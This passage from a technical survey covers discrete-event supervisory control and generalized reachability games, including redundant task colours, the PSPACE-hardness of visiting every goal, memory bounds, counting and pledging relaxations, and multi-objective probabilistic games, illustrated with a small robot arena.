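*ω-nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems with infinite behavior* (2021) studies a stronger requirement. The supervisor must be nonblocking and also prevent deadlock, in which the system stops, and livelock, in which it runs for ever without completing a task. The union argument no longer works once endless delay is ruled out. For each number n, the rule "circle n times in the hall, then go and charge" ensures that the robot charges. But a supervisor that allows everything these rules allow also lets the robot circle for ever. The weaker condition, which requires only that completion stay possible, does guarantee a single least restrictive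 supervisor.

### Redundant colours

Each colour adds a backward search to every pass of the pruning algorithm. In *Redundant Tasks in Multitasking Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Schmidt and Cury (2009) work out when a designer can drop a colour without changing the supervisor under any later safety specification. They start from a plant that is strongly nonblocking for all its colours. A colour c is redundant if every supervisor that keeps the other tasks completable also keeps c completable.

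A colour c fails this test if the plant contains a strongly connected set of states that carries every colour except c and that no uncontrollable event leaves. Once the system is inside this set, a supervisor can disable every controllable event that leaves it, which makes c impossible to complete while the other tasks remain completable.

Such a trap must exist whenever c is not redundant. Suppose a supervisor keeps the other tasks completable but lets the system reach a state from which c can never be completed. Since the plant is finite, the supervised system can then move into a strongly connected set of states that it cannot leave. This set contains all the other colours, because those tasks are still completable, but it does not contain c. No uncontrollable event leads out of the set, since the supervisor could not have disabled such an event.

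Schmidt and Cury's algorithm looks for a trap as follows:

1. Delete all states with colour c.
2. Find the strongly connected components of what remains, and keep only those in which all the other colours occur.
3. Delete each state from which an uncontrollable event leads out of its component.
4. If step 3 deleted anything and some states remain, go back to step 2.

The colour is redundant if no states are left at the end. There are at most n rounds, each taking time proportional to the larger of n and m, so the test runs in polynomial time.

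The first example is a conveyor that feeds a machine. Every part must stop at the machine and be processed before it leaves. One colour stands for an empty conveyor and the other for a machine at work. The algorithm deletes the state with the empty conveyor, which leaves two components with the machine at work. It then deletes these too, because finishing a job is uncontrollable and leads out of both. The "empty" colour is redundant because the conveyor has to become empty before the machine can work again.

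Redundancy requires more than leaving the intersection region I unchanged. In the six-state arena, adding the walkway T4 to the charging point T1 leaves I at {h, w, p}, but the walkway is not redundant when the door is closed. Deleting w leaves the charging point as a separate component, and a later supervisor could keep the robot there forever by disabling its return to the hall. If the return is instead uncontrollable, because the charger ejects the robot when its battery is full, the algorithm deletes p too. The walkway then becomes redundant, since the robot has to cross it to charge again.

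Schmidt and Cury also apply the test to a production cell with conveyors, a machine, a rotary table and a test unit. The full plant has 1,133,484 states, and a single supervisor for it has 17,355. By simplifying the cell in stages and removing redundant colours along the way, they reduce the seven colours to two and the supervisors to 161 states in total. Most of the saving in states comes from the staged simplification, since the simplified model of the whole cell has only 31 states even when no colours are removed.

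The set of removable colours is not unique. If two colours always occur on the same states, either can be removed while the other remains, but removing both could lose the task. A designer therefore has to repeat the test after each removal, and the order of removal may affect the result. The open-source library libFAUDES (2008) includes the test and a function that searches for the set of colours whose removal gives the smallest simplified model.

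## Complexity theorems: forcing a visit to every goal in the family

The all-goals region G is the only one of the four regions without a known polynomial-time algorithm. Finding it means solving a generalized reachability game, in which the agent must visit every target set in a single play. The agent's best move can depend on which goals it has already visited.

The first results came from a broader study, Alur and La Torre's *Deterministic Generators and Games for Ltl Fragments*, first presented in 2001. It covers games whose winning conditions are built from "eventually" and "and", and gives an algorithm that needs only polynomial memory but may take exponential time. One such condition is "eventually T_1, and eventually T_2, and so on". In 2010, Fijalkow and Horn showed that this special case is no easier than the whole class, but becomes much easier when the target sets are small. Bose,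 Paul and colleagues (2025) found more easy cases in *Generalised Reachability Games Revisited*, and in 2026 the two groups combined and extended their results in a joint paper.

### From a formula to an arena

PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE can be translated into it in polynomial time. The standard example is deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true.

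Such a formula has a list of variables, each with a quantifier ∀ or ∃, and a list of clauses. A clause is true if at least one of its literals is true, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The formula can be read as a game in which two players set the variables from left to right. The ∃ player sets the ∃ variables and tries to make every clause true, while the ∀ player sets the ∀ variables and tries to make some clause false. The formula is true if the ∃ player can always succeed.

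Fijalkow and Horn turn this game into an arena. Their example is

∀x ∃y ∀z (x ∨ ¬y) ∧ (¬y ∨ z)

Each variable has a choice state with edges to two literal states, one for "true" and one for "false". The agent controls the choice state for y, and the environment controls those for x and z. Both literal states lead to the next variable's choice state, except for the last two, which lead to a sink that loops to itself. The game has ten states in all. Each clause becomes a goal whose target states are its literals, so the goals are {x, ¬y} and {¬y, z}.

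A play visits one literal state for each variable and so chooses a value for each. It visits a goal exactly when those values make the corresponding clause true, so the agent can force visits to all the goals from the first choice state if and only if the formula is true. In the example, the agent wins by moving to ¬y, which belongs to both target sets.

If the second clause is (y ∨ z) instead, the agent loses. The goals are then {x, ¬y} and {y, z}. The environment moves to ¬x, so the agent can achieve the first goal only by moving to ¬y. If it does, the environment moves to ¬z and the play misses the second goal. Moving to y achieves the second goal but misses the first. The agent can force either goal alone but not both, so the first choice state lies in I but not in G.

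A formula with q variables and k clauses gives an arena with 3q + 1 states and k goals, so the translation takes polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for computing G would therefore evaluate every quantified Boolean formula in polynomial time. Evaluation is PSPACE-complete even for formulas with three literals per clause, so computing G is PSPACE-hard even when each goal has only three target states.

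The arenas can be simple too. Those in the translation have no cycles except the loop at the sink. Bose and colleagues add that these arenas have pathwidth 2, which means roughly that each one is a long, narrow strip.

### Why polynomial memory is enough

The other half of the theorem is that deciding whether a state is in G takes at most a polynomial amount of memory. This is because an agent that can win in an arena with n states and k goals can do so within kn moves.

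Suppose the agent has visited some of the goals and can still win. Until it visits another goal, the set of visited goals stays the same, so only its current state matters. It has to reach a state that achieves a new goal and from which it can still visit the rest. This is an ordinary reachability problem on n states, which an attractor strategy solves within n moves. With k goals, there are at most k such stages.

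A program can therefore decide the winner by exploring all plays of up to kn moves, one branch at a time. At an agent state, the agent must win from at least one successor, and at an environment state, from every successor. There may be exponentially many branches, but the program stores only the current one, which contains about kn states, and reuses the same memory for the next.

### Recording the goals already visited

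A faster method uses more memory. It replaces each state v with pairs (v, S), where S is the set of goals visited so far. When the token enters a target state, the method adds the corresponding goal to S. The agent wins if it reaches any pair in which S contains every goal. This turns the generalized reachability game into a reachability game with a single goal, which can be solved with one attractor computation on the pairs.

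In the six-state arena with the family {T1, T2}, where T1 is the charging point and T2 is room a, there are 24 pairs. The hall h appears in four of them, and the right move there depends on whether the robot has charged. Going through the door is a mistake before charging but the only way to finish afterwards.

For k goals there are 2^k possible sets S, so the method takes time proportional to 2^k (n + m), where m is the number of edges. The problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in the number of goals, which means that some algorithm solves it in time polynomial in the input size multiplied by a factor that depends only on k. Here the factor is 2^k, which is 1,024 for ten goals and manageable even for a large arena, but about a trillion for forty.

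There are 2^k possible sets of visited goals, but a single play passes through at most k + 1 of them because visited goals stay in the set. Alur and La Torre's algorithm uses a similar property. The automata they build to track the winning condition have exponentially many states, but every path without repeated states is short. Their search needs memory roughly proportional to the length of the longest such path, rather than to the number of states.

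### How much each player has to remember

Whenever the agent can win, it can do so with 2^k − 1 memory states. It has to remember which of the k goals it has visited, but it needs no state for having visited them all, because it has then won.

Fijalkow and Horn show that the agent sometimes needs all of this memory. Their example, which they take from earlier work by Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn, is an arena in the shape of a flower. The environment controls the centre and sends the token into one of k petals. In petal i, the agent has two options:

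- visit a state that belongs only to goal i, and return to the centre;
- visit a state that belongs to every goal except i, and stay there for ever.

The agent wins by returning to the centre the first time it enters a given petal and stopping the second time it enters that petal. When it stops in petal i, it has already visited goal i, and the final state satisfies all the other goals. If the environment never repeats a petal, the agent eventually visits every goal.

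An agent with fewer than 2^k − 1 memory states cannot guarantee a visit to every goal. Each memory state has a stopping set, the set of petals in which the agent would stop. There are 2^k − 1 sets of petals that leave out at least one petal, so one of them, X, is not the stopping set of any memory state. At each visit to the centre, the environment can therefore choose a petal that is in X or the agent's current stopping set, but not both. If the petal is in X, the agent returns to the centre; otherwise it stops. If the agent never stops, it visits only the goals of petals in X, so it misses at least one goal. If it stops, it does so in a petal outside X, whose goal it has not visited before and will not visit in the final state.

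With five goals the flower has 16 states, and the agent needs 31 memory states to win.

The environment needs less memory when it can win. If it can still prevent the agent from completing the family after the agent has visited all the goals in a set S, the same strategy works when the agent has visited only some of them. The environment can therefore replace the set of visited goals with any larger set from which it still wins. For each state of the arena, it needs to consider only the largest such sets, none of which contains another. A collection of subsets of k goals with this property has at most "k choose ⌊k/2⌋" members, the number of ways to choose half of the goals, rounded down. With five goals, this is 10.

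This bound is also exact. In Fijalkow and Horn's example with five goals, the agent picks two goals to visit, the environment picks two, and the agent picks two more. The environment wins by repeating the agent's first pair, since the play then visits at most four goals. If the environment picks any other pair, the play has visited at least three goals before the last round, and the agent can visit the rest. The environment therefore has to remember which of the ten pairs the agent picked first.

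The agent cannot save memory in the same way because, unlike the environment, it has to visit every goal. It could act as if it had visited fewer goals than it has without making a losing move, but it might then visit the same goals again and again and never finish.

*Playing Safe, Ten Years Later* (Colcombet, Fijalkow and Horn, 2022) extends the environment's bound to all safety objectives, where a player must prevent certain sequences of events. Each history has a set of continuations that still satisfy the objective. If one history's set contains another's, the player can treat the first history as if it were the second. The number of memory states needed is therefore the size of the largest collection of such sets in which none contains another. The result holds when each state of the arena has finitely many outgoing edges. In a generalized reachability game, the environment's objective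 is to prevent the play from visiting every goal in the family, and the formula again gives "k choose ⌊k/2⌋".

### The chain theorem

Fijalkow and Horn proved in 2010 that when every goal has a single target state, G = I if the winning regions are nested, and G is empty otherwise.

Let t_i be the target state of T_i. One can number the goals so that the nested regions satisfy W_1 ⊆ W_2 ⊆ … ⊆ W_k. From a state in I, the agent can force a visit to t_1. Since t_1 lies in W_1, it also lies in W_2, so the agent can force a visit to t_2 from there. The agent continues this way up to t_k. Every state in I is therefore in G.

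If the regions do not form a chain, there are two targets that each lie outside the other's winning region, so the environment wins from every state. It moves arbitrarily until the play visits one of the two, if it ever does, and then keeps the token away from the other.

*Generalized reachability games* (Fijalkow, 2018) gives exact bounds on the memory required for these strategies. The agent needs k memory states to remember its current target, and the environment needs two to remember whether it has begun to avoid one of the two targets.

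In the six-state arena, W1 lies inside W2, so the theorem gives G = I = {h, w, p} for {T1, T2}. The order of the chain explains why the robot has to charge before it enters room a. Adding the landing {d} as a goal lengthens the chain, because its winning region {h, w, p, d} lies between W1 and W2. The robot can visit p, d and a in that order, and G is still {h, w, p}.

W2 and W3 do not form a chain, because W2 includes room a but not room b, and W3 includes b but not a. So G is empty for {T2, T3}, although I contains four states. G is also empty for every larger family of single-state goals that includes both rooms, because one incompatible pair is enough to make it empty.

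Applying the theorem takes polynomial time, since it requires computing k attractors and checking, for each pair of goals, whether one target lies in the winning region of the other. *Temporal Explorability Games* (2024) gives the same kind of condition for games in which every state is a goal. The agent wins from s if it can force a visit from s to each state and if, for any two states, it can force a visit from at least one of them to the other.

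The proof fails for larger target sets because the agent may reach a goal in several places and may be able to continue from only some of them. For example, suppose the goals are T2 = {a} and {p, b}. The winning region of {p, b} is {h, w, p, d, b}, so the two regions don't form a chain. But the robot can achieve both goals by charging at p and then entering room a. From the landing, it can achieve either goal but not both. So I = {h, w, p, d} and G = {h, w, p}, which means G is neither empty nor equal to I.

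### Families with a few larger goals

Many families may consist mostly of single-state goals. In 2025, Bose and colleagues showed that the running time for such families need only be exponential in the number of larger goals. Their algorithm runs in time proportional to m·s·2^r, where s is the number of goals with one target state and r is the number with several. With 100 single-state goals and three larger ones, the factor s·2^r is 800, compared with 2^103, or about 10^31, for the earlier method.

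The saving comes from the chain theorem. If the agent can visit all the goals, it can certainly visit all the single-state ones, so their winning regions must form a chain. This gives an order t_1, …, t_s in which the agent can always visit them, and there is no need to keep a separate record of every combination. The algorithm works backwards along this order:

1. Replace each state v with pairs (v, S), where S now records only the larger goals that the play has visited.
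2. Find every S for which the agent, starting from t_s, can still visit all the remaining larger goals.
3. Find every S for which the agent, starting from t_{s−1}, can reach t_s with one of the sets found in step 2.
4. Repeat this for each earlier target, and finally for the start state.

Each step computes one attractor on at most m·2^r edges. The running time stays polynomial as long as r, the number of larger goals, grows no faster than the logarithm of the size of the game.

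With only one larger goal, the test is simpler still. Somewhere along the chain, the agent must be able to detour to the larger goal and arrive at a state from which it can still force a visit to the next single-state target. If it has no targets left to visit, any state of the larger goal will do. Suppose we add the larger goal {b, d} to the robot's family {T1, T2}. After charging at p, the robot can go to d, from which it can still reach room a. Entering room b would also achieve the larger goal, but the robot could not then reach a.

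### Arenas with only one player

If the environment controls every state, the agent has no choices, so G = I whatever the size of the target sets. From any state outside I, the environment can follow a path that avoids some target set T_i and repeats no state until it closes a loop. Deciding whether such a path exists is in NL, the class of problems that a program can solve by guessing its moves and storing only a few positions in the graph. Every problem in NL can be solved in polynomial time.

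If the agent controls every state, the general problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and here the solution is a path of at most kn moves that visits every target set. Hardness follows from the same translation of formulas. If every variable has the quantifier ∃, the agent controls every choice, and the question becomes whether some assignment satisfies all the clauses, which is NP-complete with three literals per clause.

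With two target states per goal, an agent that controls every state can decide in polynomial time whether it can visit them all. Fijalkow and Horn translate the question into a formula with two literals per clause, for which fast methods exist. After they discard target states that the agent cannot reach from the start, each remaining target state gets a variable, which is true if the agent plans to visit that state. There are two kinds of clause:

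- for each goal, the agent must plan to visit at least one of its target states;
- for any two target states with no path between them in either direction, the agent must not plan to visit both.

If an assignment satisfies these clauses, then for any two chosen states there is a path from at least one to the other. Paths can be joined end to end, so the agent can arrange all the chosen states in a single order.

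For example, suppose the robot has to achieve {a, p} and {b, w}. The first kind of clause requires a or p, and b or w. The only two target states with no path between them are a and b, so the second kind rules out choosing both. The robot can choose p and w, a and w, or p and b.

The table shows how the difficulty depends on the players and the size of the target sets. All problems marked NL-complete can be solved in polynomial time.

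| Who controls states | One target state per goal | At most two | At most three, or any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and environment | polynomial | open | PSPACE-complete |
| Agent only | NL-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Environment only | NL-complete | NL-complete | NL-complete |

### Goals with two target states

The complexity of the two-player game in which every goal has at most two target states has been open since 2010. The translation from formulas gives no hardness result here, because quantified Boolean formulas with two literals per clause can be evaluated in polynomial time. The chain theorem does not apply either, because the agent may reach a goal at either of two states. According to Fijalkow, the complexity could be anywhere between polynomial time and PSPACE.

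The agent may still need exponential memory in these games. In an example with an even number k of goals, the goals are split into k/2 pairs, and the environment first chooses one goal from each pair for the play to visit. The agent then chooses one goal from each pair. To visit every goal, it must always choose the goal the environment did not, so it must remember all the environment's choices. This requires 2^(k/2+1) − 1 memory states, or seven for four goals.

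The environment seems to need much less memory. In the worst known case, which follows an idea of Christof Löding, it needs four memory states. The agent visits three of four goals, and the environment then chooses among four exits, each leading to all the goals except one. The environment wins only if it chooses the exit that does not lead to the goal the agent has yet to visit.

In 2018, Fijalkow conjectured that four memory states are always enough for the environment, and that two are enough if the arena has no cycles. A proof of the first claim would put the problem in coNP^NP, a class inside PSPACE that most theorists believe to be smaller, because one could guess a strategy for the environment and test it by solving a game for the agent alone. The joint paper of 2026 still lists the complexity of this case as the major open problem.

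### What the hardness means for an agent that keeps goals open

The theorems concern an agent that has to visit all the goals, whereas an agent that waits for an announcement only has to stay in K. In the flower, the waiting agent can return to the centre from every petal, and all goals stay winnable. Once goal i is announced, the agent visits it directly if the environment sends the token into petal i. Otherwise it stops in the petal it enters, whose final state belongs to goal i. It never has to remember which petals it has visited. An agent that gets no announcement and must visit every goal needs 31 memory states in the five-petal flower.

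The waiting agent's problem is also easy to decide on the arenas built from formulas. Every play ends in the sink, which belongs to no target set, so the agent cannot keep any goal winnable forever, and K and R are both empty. We can see this without evaluating the formula, even though deciding whether the start state is in G is PSPACE-hard.

The hardness does affect a waiting agent if visits made before the announcement count. In an arena built from a formula, no goal can be reached from the sink, so the agent must visit every goal before the play gets there. It can do this exactly when the formula is true, so deciding which states are acceptable is PSPACE-hard.

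Even the polynomial results assume an explicit list of all the arena's states. If the state of a building includes the positions of 40 independent switches, the arena has about a trillion states for each position of the robot, and computing I or K by going through them one by one would be impractical. PSPACE-hardness, however, concerns the worst case. With a dozen goals and an arena of ordinary size, computing G exactly multiplies the work by about 4,000, which a computer can handle, and goals with a single target state add little work.

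## Relaxations: serving most goals, or each goal with some probability

The all-goals region G is often empty, as it is for every family that includes both rooms of the six-state arena. When it is empty, an agent can still try to visit as many goals as possible or give each goal some probability of being visited.

### Counting visits and pledging goals

In 2025, Bose and colleagues introduced two problems of this kind. In both, the agent has to reach a given number m of goals:

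- in the counting problem, it must visit at least m goals, no matter which;
- in the pledging problem, it must name m goals before play starts and then visit all of them.

Their example has five goals with one target state each: u1, u2, u3, u4 and v. At the start state s, the agent moves either to v or to a state u that belongs to no goal. At u, the environment decides which of u1 to u4 the play visits, but it cannot prevent the play from visiting at least two of them. Moving to u therefore guarantees the agent at least two goals, while moving to v achieves only one. But v is the only goal the agent can commit in advance to reaching, because the environment can avoid any one of the other four.

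What the environment knows determines which of the two numbers matters. Suppose somebody draws one of the five goals at random, and neither player learns the result until the play is over. An agent that moves to u then succeeds with probability at least 2/5, and one that moves to v with probability 1/5. If the environment knows the draw but the agent doesn't, moving to u may fail every time, while moving to v still succeeds with probability 1/5.

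Pledging also requires the agent to start in the winning region of each of the m goals it pledges, while counting does not. For example, the start state s lies in only one of the five winning regions, that of v, yet the agent can force two visits from s.

If the agent controls every state, the two problems have the same answer, because the agent can plan its whole route and pledge the goals along it. The next table applies a threshold of m goals to the robot's family {T1, T2, T3}, the charging point and the two rooms. In the first column of regions, somebody names the goal now, and the agent must be able to reach at least m of the three possible goals. In the second, the agent must be able to stay in such states until somebody names the goal. In the last, nobody names a goal, and the agent must visit at least m of them.

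| m | Goal named now | Goal named later | No announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all six states | all six states | all six states |
| 2 | {h, w, p, d} | {h, w, p} | {h, w, p} |
| 3 | {h, w, p} | {h, w, p} | empty |

The row for m = 3 contains I, K and G. If we accept one failure out of three, the landing d is acceptable when the goal is named now, but not when the robot has to wait. Without an announcement, the hall, the walkway and the charging point become acceptable again, because the robot can charge and then enter one of the rooms.

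### Why counting is harder than pledging

When each goal has a single target state, Bose and colleagues find the largest possible pledge in polynomial time:

1. Draw a new graph whose points are the start state and the target states, with an arrow from x to y if the agent can force a visit to y from x.
2. Group the points into strongly connected components, and give each component a weight equal to the number of targets in it.
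3. Find the path with the greatest total weight, starting from the component of the start state.

The agent can visit all the targets on this path in order. By the chain theorem, the targets of any pledge it can keep lie on a single path, so no larger pledge is possible. For the robot in the hall, arrows go from h to p, a and b, and from p to a and b. The heaviest paths go through p to one of the rooms, so the robot can pledge two goals.

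Counting is coNP-hard even for goals with a single target state, so it has no polynomial algorithm unless P = NP. The proof uses a game on points joined by lines, in which every point is a goal. The agent picks a line, the environment moves the token to one of its two ends, and this repeats forever. The environment can limit the play to at most ℓ goals exactly when the points have a vertex cover of size at most ℓ, meaning a set of at most ℓ points that touches every line. Deciding whether such a cover exists is NP-complete. If one exists, the environment can always move the token to a point in it. Otherwise, the agent picks every line in turn, and the token visits at least one end of each. The visited points then form a vertex cover, so there must be more than ℓ of them.

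For example, it takes two corners of a triangle to touch all three sides, so the agent can force visits to two corners. It cannot guarantee a visit to any particular corner, because when the agent picks a side, the environment can always choose the other end. If 100 points are all joined to each other, the agent can force visits to 99 of them, but from a state where it has just picked a line, it still cannot guarantee a visit to any particular point.

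The 2025 paper classed this case of the counting problem as NP-complete. The 2026 paper instead states that it is coNP-hard, which fits the proof, because a small vertex cover corresponds to a win for the environment, not the agent. Whether the problem is also in coNP is still open.

Deciding whether the agent can visit a given number of the goals is PSPACE-complete when goals may have two target states. The complexity of visiting all the goals is still open in that case. To prove PSPACE-completeness, Bose and colleagues use a construction from 1976 that replaces each clause of three literals with ten clauses of at most two. If the original clause is true, some value of one extra variable makes seven of the ten true, but if it is false, no value makes more than six true. The agent can therefore visit seven tenths of the goals in the resulting arena exactly when the original formula is true.

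| Problem | Who controls states | One target state per goal | At most two | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | agent and environment | coNP-hard | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Counting | agent only | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Counting | environment only | polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Pledging | agent and environment | polynomial | NP-hard, otherwise open | PSPACE-complete |
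| Pledging | agent only | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Pledging | environment only | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |

Pledging is easy when the environment controls every state, because the agent can pledge exactly those goals whose winning regions contain the start state.

All these hardness results require m to grow with the number of goals. For m = 1, the agent only has to reach the union of the target sets, so one attractor computation solves the game. For m = 2 and 100 goals, the agent only has to track which goal it has visited so far, if any, which gives 101 cases at each state.

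### Goals of unequal importance

Counting goals treats them all alike, although some may matter more or be more likely to be demanded. In *Games with Weighted Multiple Objectives* (2024), Kupferman and Shenwald give each goal a weight, and the agent tries to maximize the total weight of the goals it visits. Counting is the special case in which all weights are equal. Bose and colleagues cite this work for the result that polynomial memory is enough for the counting problem. Kupferman and Shenwald do not examine how the difficulty depends on the size of the target sets.

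Weights can change which states are acceptable. Suppose room a has weight 3, while room b and the charging point each have weight 1. If the robot must collect at least 3, it may start anywhere except in room b. If it must collect at least 4, it must start in {h, w, p} so that it can charge before entering a. It cannot collect 5 from any state. For single-state goals, the pledging algorithm still works if each component's weight is the sum of the weights of its targets.

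Suppose each goal's weight is the probability that it will be demanded, and the environment doesn't know which goal that will be. Then the total weight of the goals a play has visited is the probability that it has visited the demanded one. An agent that maximizes this total may ignore an unlikely goal completely. To prevent this, we can instead require a minimum probability of success for each goal.

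### A coin flip at the landing

From the landing d, the robot can reach either room with certainty if somebody names the room first. If nobody does, it can choose at random, entering a with probability x and b with probability 1 − x. The achievable pairs of probabilities are therefore (x, 1 − x), for x between 0 and 1, and all pairs that are no larger in either coordinate.

Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014) use the same kind of fork in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* to show that an agent may need randomness. A deterministic strategy always gives one branch probability 0, so the agent must flip a fair coin to give each branch a probability of at least 1/2.

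From the hall, the robot can do better by charging first and then tossing the coin. This achieves T1, T2 and T3 with probabilities 1, x and 1 − x. With x = 1/2, each goal has a probability of at least 1/2, even though G is empty.

The same idea works for any family of goals. Graf, Lin and Majumdar (2026) prove in *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* that a single strategy can give every goal a positive probability exactly when the agent can do so for each goal alone. To do this, the agent picks one of the k single-goal strategies uniformly at random and follows it throughout. The theorem also covers games that involve chance.

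In an arena without chance, this leads to a simple connection between I and G. Suppose that nobody announces the goal and the agent must reach each of the k goals with probability at least r. The permitted region depends on r as follows:

- If r is positive and at most 1/k, the region is I. From a state in I, the random choice among k winning strategies gives each goal a probability of at least 1/k. From a state outside I, the environment can keep the probability of some goal at 0.
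- If r is greater than 1 − 1/k, the region is G. From a state outside G, the environment can ensure that every play misses at least one goal. The k probabilities of missing a goal then add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 1/k.

For two goals, both limits are 1/2, so the region is I for thresholds up to 1/2 and G above that. With {T2, T3}, it is {h, w, p, d} for every positive r up to 1/2 and empty for larger r. With more goals, other regions can appear between the two limits. The region can be computed in polynomial time for thresholds up to 1/k, where it is I, but computing it is PSPACE-hard above 1 − 1/k, where it is G. However, a guarantee of 1/k is weak when there are many goals, since with 40 goals it is only 2.5% for each.

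### Trade-offs in Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, chance replaces the opponent, and even an agent that knows its goal may be unable to reach it with certainty. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, whose conference version appeared in 2007, study how well one strategy can serve several goals there. They call a vector (r_1, …, r_k) achievable if some strategy satisfies

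Pr(visit T_i) ≥ r_i for every i.

An achievable vector is Pareto optimal if no other achievable vector is at least as large in every coordinate. These vectors form the Pareto curve, which shows the trade-offs between the goals.

In one example, the agent has three actions. The first action reaches goal 1 with probability 0.6 and never reaches goal 2. The second reaches goal 2 with probability 0.8 and never reaches goal 1. The third reaches each goal with probability 0.5. The agent can also choose between actions at random. If it takes the third action with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, it reaches goal 1 with probability 0.3 and goal 2 with probability 0.62.

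If the goal is announced before the agent acts, the agent can reach the first goal with probability 0.6 or the second with probability 0.8. Without an announcement, it can guarantee a probability of at most 0.5 for both. The start state is therefore acceptable for thresholds up to 0.6 with an announcement and up to 0.5 without one. In general, with an announcement, each goal's winning region is replaced by the set of states from which the agent can reach that goal with probability at least r, and the permitted region is the intersection of these sets. Without an announcement, a state is acceptable if the vector (r, …, r) is achievable from it.

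Etessami and colleagues decide whether a vector is achievable by solving a linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints. They first assume that play never leaves a target state, and they remove states from which no target is reachable. For each remaining state v outside the targets and each action c, the program has a variable y(v, c) ≥ 0, the expected number of times the agent takes c at v. The variables must satisfy

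Σ_c y(v, c) − Σ_{v′, c′} P(v | v′, c′) · y(v′, c′) = α(v),

where P(v | v′, c′) is the probability of moving from v′ to v under action c′, and α(v) is the probability of starting at v. The equation requires the expected number of departures from v, less the expected number of arrivals, to equal the probability of starting there. The probability of reaching T_i is the total expected number of arrivals in its states, because the play can arrive in a target state only once.

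At the landing, the only constraint is y(d, a) + y(d, b) = 1, which gives the pairs (x, 1 − x) again. Any solution gives a strategy that takes c at v with probability y(v, c) divided by the sum of the variables for v. This strategy depends only on the current state, so the agent needs randomness but no memory.

The program has polynomial size, so checking one vector takes polynomial time. Describing the whole Pareto curve exactly may take longer. Etessami and colleagues construct processes with n states and two goals whose curves have at least n^(c log n) corners, for some constant c > 0, which grows faster than any polynomial. But for a fixed number of goals, they can approximate the curve to within a factor of 1 + ε in time polynomial in the size of the process and 1/ε.

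Many targets are not dead ends, so the agent may have to remember which goals it has visited. The running time is then exponential in the number of goals but polynomial in the size of the process. Randour and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete if every goal must be reached with probability 1. Their proof takes the translation from formulas and replaces the environment's choices with fair coin tosses. They also show that the problem takes polynomial time when the target sets are nested, T_1 ⊆ T_2 ⊆ … ⊆ T_k, and that the memory required then grows only linearly with k. For example, the targets could be a room, the floor it is on and the whole building, each with its own minimum probability.

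Slightly lowering the required probability can greatly reduce the memory an agent needs. Another of their examples resembles the earlier game with k/2 pairs of goals, except that chance makes the first choice in each pair. To visit every goal with certainty, the agent needs 2^(k/2) memory states, or about a million for 40 goals. If it tosses a fair coin for each pair, it needs no memory and reaches each goal with probability 3/4, because it misses a goal only if chance and the coin both pick the other one.

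With a probability threshold, it also matters when the threshold applies, which is not an issue when success must be certain. Suppose a move leads with probability 0.9 to a hall from which every goal is winnable, and otherwise to a dead end that contains no goal. Before the move, the agent can reach each goal with probability 0.9. If a threshold of 0.8 applies only at the start, the agent may make the move. If the threshold must hold at every moment until somebody names the goal, the move is forbidden because it may lead to the dead end. The waiting region K corresponds to the stricter rule.

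### Opponents and chance together

A stochastic game has an agent, an environment and some states where chance determines the next state. The agent must achieve a vector of probabilities, one for each goal, against every strategy of the environment. *Approximating Values of Generalized-Reachability Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that approximates the set of achievable vectors to any desired precision, for any number of goals.

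The algorithm stores a set of vectors for each state and repeatedly updates it from the sets of the successor states. At an agent state, it takes the union of the successors' sets and adds all mixtures of their vectors, because the agent may choose at random. At an environment state, it keeps only the vectors that appear in every successor's set. At a random state, it averages the successors' sets, weighted by probability. At a target state of T_i, it allows every value up to 1 in coordinate i.

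The vectors the agent can achieve at the landing d depend on who chooses the next room. Room a gives the vector (1, 0) and room b gives (0, 1), along with every vector below them. If the agent controls d, it can achieve any pair (x, 1 − x). If a fair coin decides, the best vector is (0.5, 0.5). If the environment controls d, the agent can guarantee only vectors that both rooms give. The only such vector is (0, 0), so the agent cannot guarantee a positive probability of reaching either room.

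Starting with the vector (0, …, 0) at every state gives lower bounds that converge to the true set. Upper bounds are harder because of cycles. Suppose two agent states lead to each other, and the only way out gives a 0.3 probability of reaching the goal. If both start with an estimate of 1, neither estimate falls, because each state can move to the other. For a single goal, an earlier method lowers the estimates in such a cycle to the value of its best exit. With several goals, the best exit depends on how much the agent values each goal, and the environment may block a different exit for each trade-off. Ashok and colleagues therefore divide the possible trade-offs into finitely many groups, within which the environment's order of preference stays the same, and lower the estimates for each group separately.

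One can stop the algorithm at any time and read off the current bounds, but there is no known limit on how long it takes to reach a given precision. One obstacle is that the agent may need infinite memory, and its strategy may use arbitrarily small probabilities.

### Which questions remain open

A designer may require some goals with probability 1 and others only with positive probability. For instance, the robot in the hall can be certain to charge and still have some chance of entering each room. Graf and colleagues show that deciding whether an agent can meet such requirements is PSPACE-complete. The agent can meet them exactly when, for each goal that needs only positive probability, it has a strategy that reaches that goal with positive probability and all the probability-1 goals with probability 1. It then chooses among these strategies at random.

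The theory is less complete if requirements can also contain alternatives. Graf and colleagues give a small game in which neither player has a winning strategy. The agent moves to s1 or s2, and at s1 the environment moves to s3 or s4. The agent must either reach s3 with probability 1, or reach both s2 and s4 with positive probability. If the agent always moves to s1, the environment can win by sometimes choosing s4. If the agent sometimes moves to s2, the environment can win by always choosing s3. But the agent has a winning reply to each of these environment strategies, so the environment has no winning strategy either. When requirements can combine "and" and "or" freely, including requirements to stay within a set of states with positive probability, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a program can guess and check in exponential time. Nobody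 knows whether the problem is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always gives the correct answer.

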